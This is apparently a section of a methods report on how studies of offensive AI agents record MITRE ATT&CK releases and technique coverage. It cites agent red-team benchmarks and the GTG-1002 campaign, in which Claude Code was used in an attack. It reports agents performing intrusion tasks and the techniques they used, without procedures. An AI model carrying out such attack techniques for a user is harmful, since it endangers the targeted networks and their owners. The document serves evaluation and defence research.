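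### How published evaluations identify ATT&CK

Six works from 2025 and 2026, a small sample chosen for convenience, give a rough idea of current practice but don't represent the field. Only Guru and colleagues give a release number where they introduce ATT&CK. The other five identify ATT&CK by a citation, a date or its name alone, although a release number may appear in an appendix or in their code.

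*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave et al., 2025) tests AI agents on practice machines. It cites "MITRE Corporation, 2025", which could mean v16, v17 or v18, since each was current at some point that year. The paper describes its tasks as covering seven ATT&CK tactics, but only Reconnaissance is the name of a tactic. Others, such as Web Exploitation and Active Directory Attacks, are the researchers' own categories. Every agent failed the man-in-the-middle tasks, which involve intercepting network traffic. An agent that succeeded at everything else would cover six of the seven categories, or 86%, but this can't be compared with GTG-1002's 13 of 14 tactics.

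A reader can sometimes infer a range of releases from other details. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI helps attackers with each step of an attack. Its summary reports more help for Execution, Impact and Initial Access than for "the other eleven" tactics. The total of 14 tactics fits any release from v8 to v18.

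*APT-Agent* (2026) and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cite MITRE's website with access dates of 8 October and 1 June 2025, respectively. Version 17 was current on both dates. An access date is more useful than a year, but it identifies only the version on the website that day. If a language model assigned the labels from memory, they could still come from an older version.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), also in the sample, tests AI agents as defenders by asking them to find attacks in Windows event logs. In the abstract, the attacks span 86 sub-techniques and 12 tactics, but the best model is reported to reach the passing score on 5 of 13 tactics. The extra tactic may come from a different way of assigning techniques to tactics. Readers could check this with the ATT&CK release number and a list of labels.

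Evaluators can avoid the problem by measuring an agent's success instead of its techniques. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) measures how many web vulnerabilities an agent exploits and how far it gets inside simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks when it had the least information. A new ATT&CK release doesn't affect these scores, but evaluators can learn little from them about which behaviours the agent used to succeed.

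### What a comparable study has to publish

Other researchers can compare a coverage figure with their own, or translate it later, if the study publishes the following.

| Information | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact release | v20.1 | Readers don't know which definitions or totals apply. |
| Domain | Enterprise only | Including Mobile adds 125 entries to the v20 denominator. |
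| Level of detail | Techniques, with sub-techniques counted under their parents | The same labels can give a count of 22 or 26. |
| Retired identifiers | Translated to v20.1, with a list of changes | Dropped labels look like behaviour that never happened. |
| Labeler and prompt | The model's exact name, the full prompt and any human checks | Readers can't repeat the labeling or look for old codes in the prompt. |
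| Evidence for each label | A quotation from the transcript | Nobody can decide which code fits after MITRE changes a definition. |

MITRE's file for GTG-1002 is a good model for much of this. It gives the release as "19", names the Enterprise domain and explains each label in a sentence. But "19" could mean v19.0, v19.1 or v19.2, and the file doesn't identify who or what assigned the labels.

*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes its labeler well. It names the model, GPT-5.1, and publishes the prompt, which tells the model to list every technique that the attack code uses or implies. Two researchers with experience imitating attackers then reviewed the results and looked for techniques the model had missed. These details matter when comparing coverage because a model that suggests techniques freely will produce a higher count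 than one that suggests few, even with the same ATT&CK release and the same transcript.

The choice between counting techniques and counting sub-techniques can also affect agents unequally. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* found that its system could still identify most techniques when an attack was interrupted, but identified sub-techniques better when it saw the whole procedure. If one agent often runs out of time, its transcripts may support fewer sub-technique labels, and a study that counts only sub-techniques could underestimate how much that agent did. Publishing both technique and sub-technique counts would reveal this.

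A study of many agents or accounts should publish the labels for each one, with names removed, because totals for each code aren't enough to get exact counts after codes are merged. For example, T1562.001 (stopping a security tool) and T1562.006 (blocking a tool's reports) both became T1685. If 30 accounts used the first and 20 used the second, labels for each account would give the exact number that used T1685. With only the totals, it could be anywhere from 30, if all 20 are among the 30, to 50, if the groups don't overlap.

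Researchers also need to report the number of runs, the time allowed and the systems in the test. An agent that attacks only a Linux server has no opportunity to use Windows techniques, so its coverage isn't comparable with that of an agent given different targets, even if researchers label both agents' transcripts with the same ATT&CK release.

### Whether pinning hides new behaviour

If studies fix a single release, their labels can't cover anything MITRE added later. This is a drawback for studies of AI agents because MITRE has recently added techniques for AI-related behaviour. In v19, these covered attackers who query public AI services or generate content. In the v20 release notes, MITRE announces further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in Enterprise. MITRE added only five techniques and four sub-techniques to Enterprise in that release, so this group has at most nine new entries.

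A study that kept to v18 would have no specific label for the documentation that Claude wrote for GTG-1002. If agents began to write much more documentation of this kind, the study's coverage figures might not change.

Moving to the newest release solves only part of the problem. MITRE's v19 mapping of GTG-1002 has labels for obtaining Claude Code and for the content it produced, but none for how it chained techniques together. Guru and colleagues found the same gap in v18. Counting techniques doesn't fill it, since the count correlated with risk at only 0.27 in their data. One of the v20 techniques might fit, depending on its exact definition.

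All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched an ATT&CK entry, but v18 may not have covered everything the accounts did. Behaviour with no matching technique could easily have been lost when the researchers extracted techniques from their summaries. A labeler can record such behaviour by choosing "no suitable entry" and describing it in a few words, then search those descriptions when MITRE adds new techniques.

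The best answer to the objection is to publish two mappings, one to a fixed release for comparisons over time and one to the current release for new behaviour. Suppose researchers test an agent in 2025 and its successor in 2026, keep both sets of transcripts and label them with both releases:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques under v18 | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| Techniques under v20 | 25 | 31 | 6 |

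Under v18, the newer agent used two more techniques than the older one. Under v20, it used six more, because v20 also includes two AI-related techniques and divides interference with defences more finely. Both comparisons are valid, but comparing the 2025 result under v18 with the 2026 result under v20 would be misleading. The difference would be seven, which mixes changes in the agent with changes in the catalogue.

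Reviewers can do the second mapping without labeling everything again. From v18 to v20, MITRE added 32 Enterprise entries, 15 of which replaced revoked ones. After translating the old labels and checking any doubtful ones, reviewers only have to search the transcripts for behavior that fits the other 17 new entries.

A study can supplement either mapping with a record of how independently the agent acted. Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories that apply across techniques, for behaviours such as autonomous decision-making. Until it does, a study can note whether a person or the agent chose each action. For GTG-1002, this would separate the agent's own decisions about what to probe from the final download of stolen data, which a person directed. Researchers could then compare how independently two agents worked even if their ATT&CK labels were identical.
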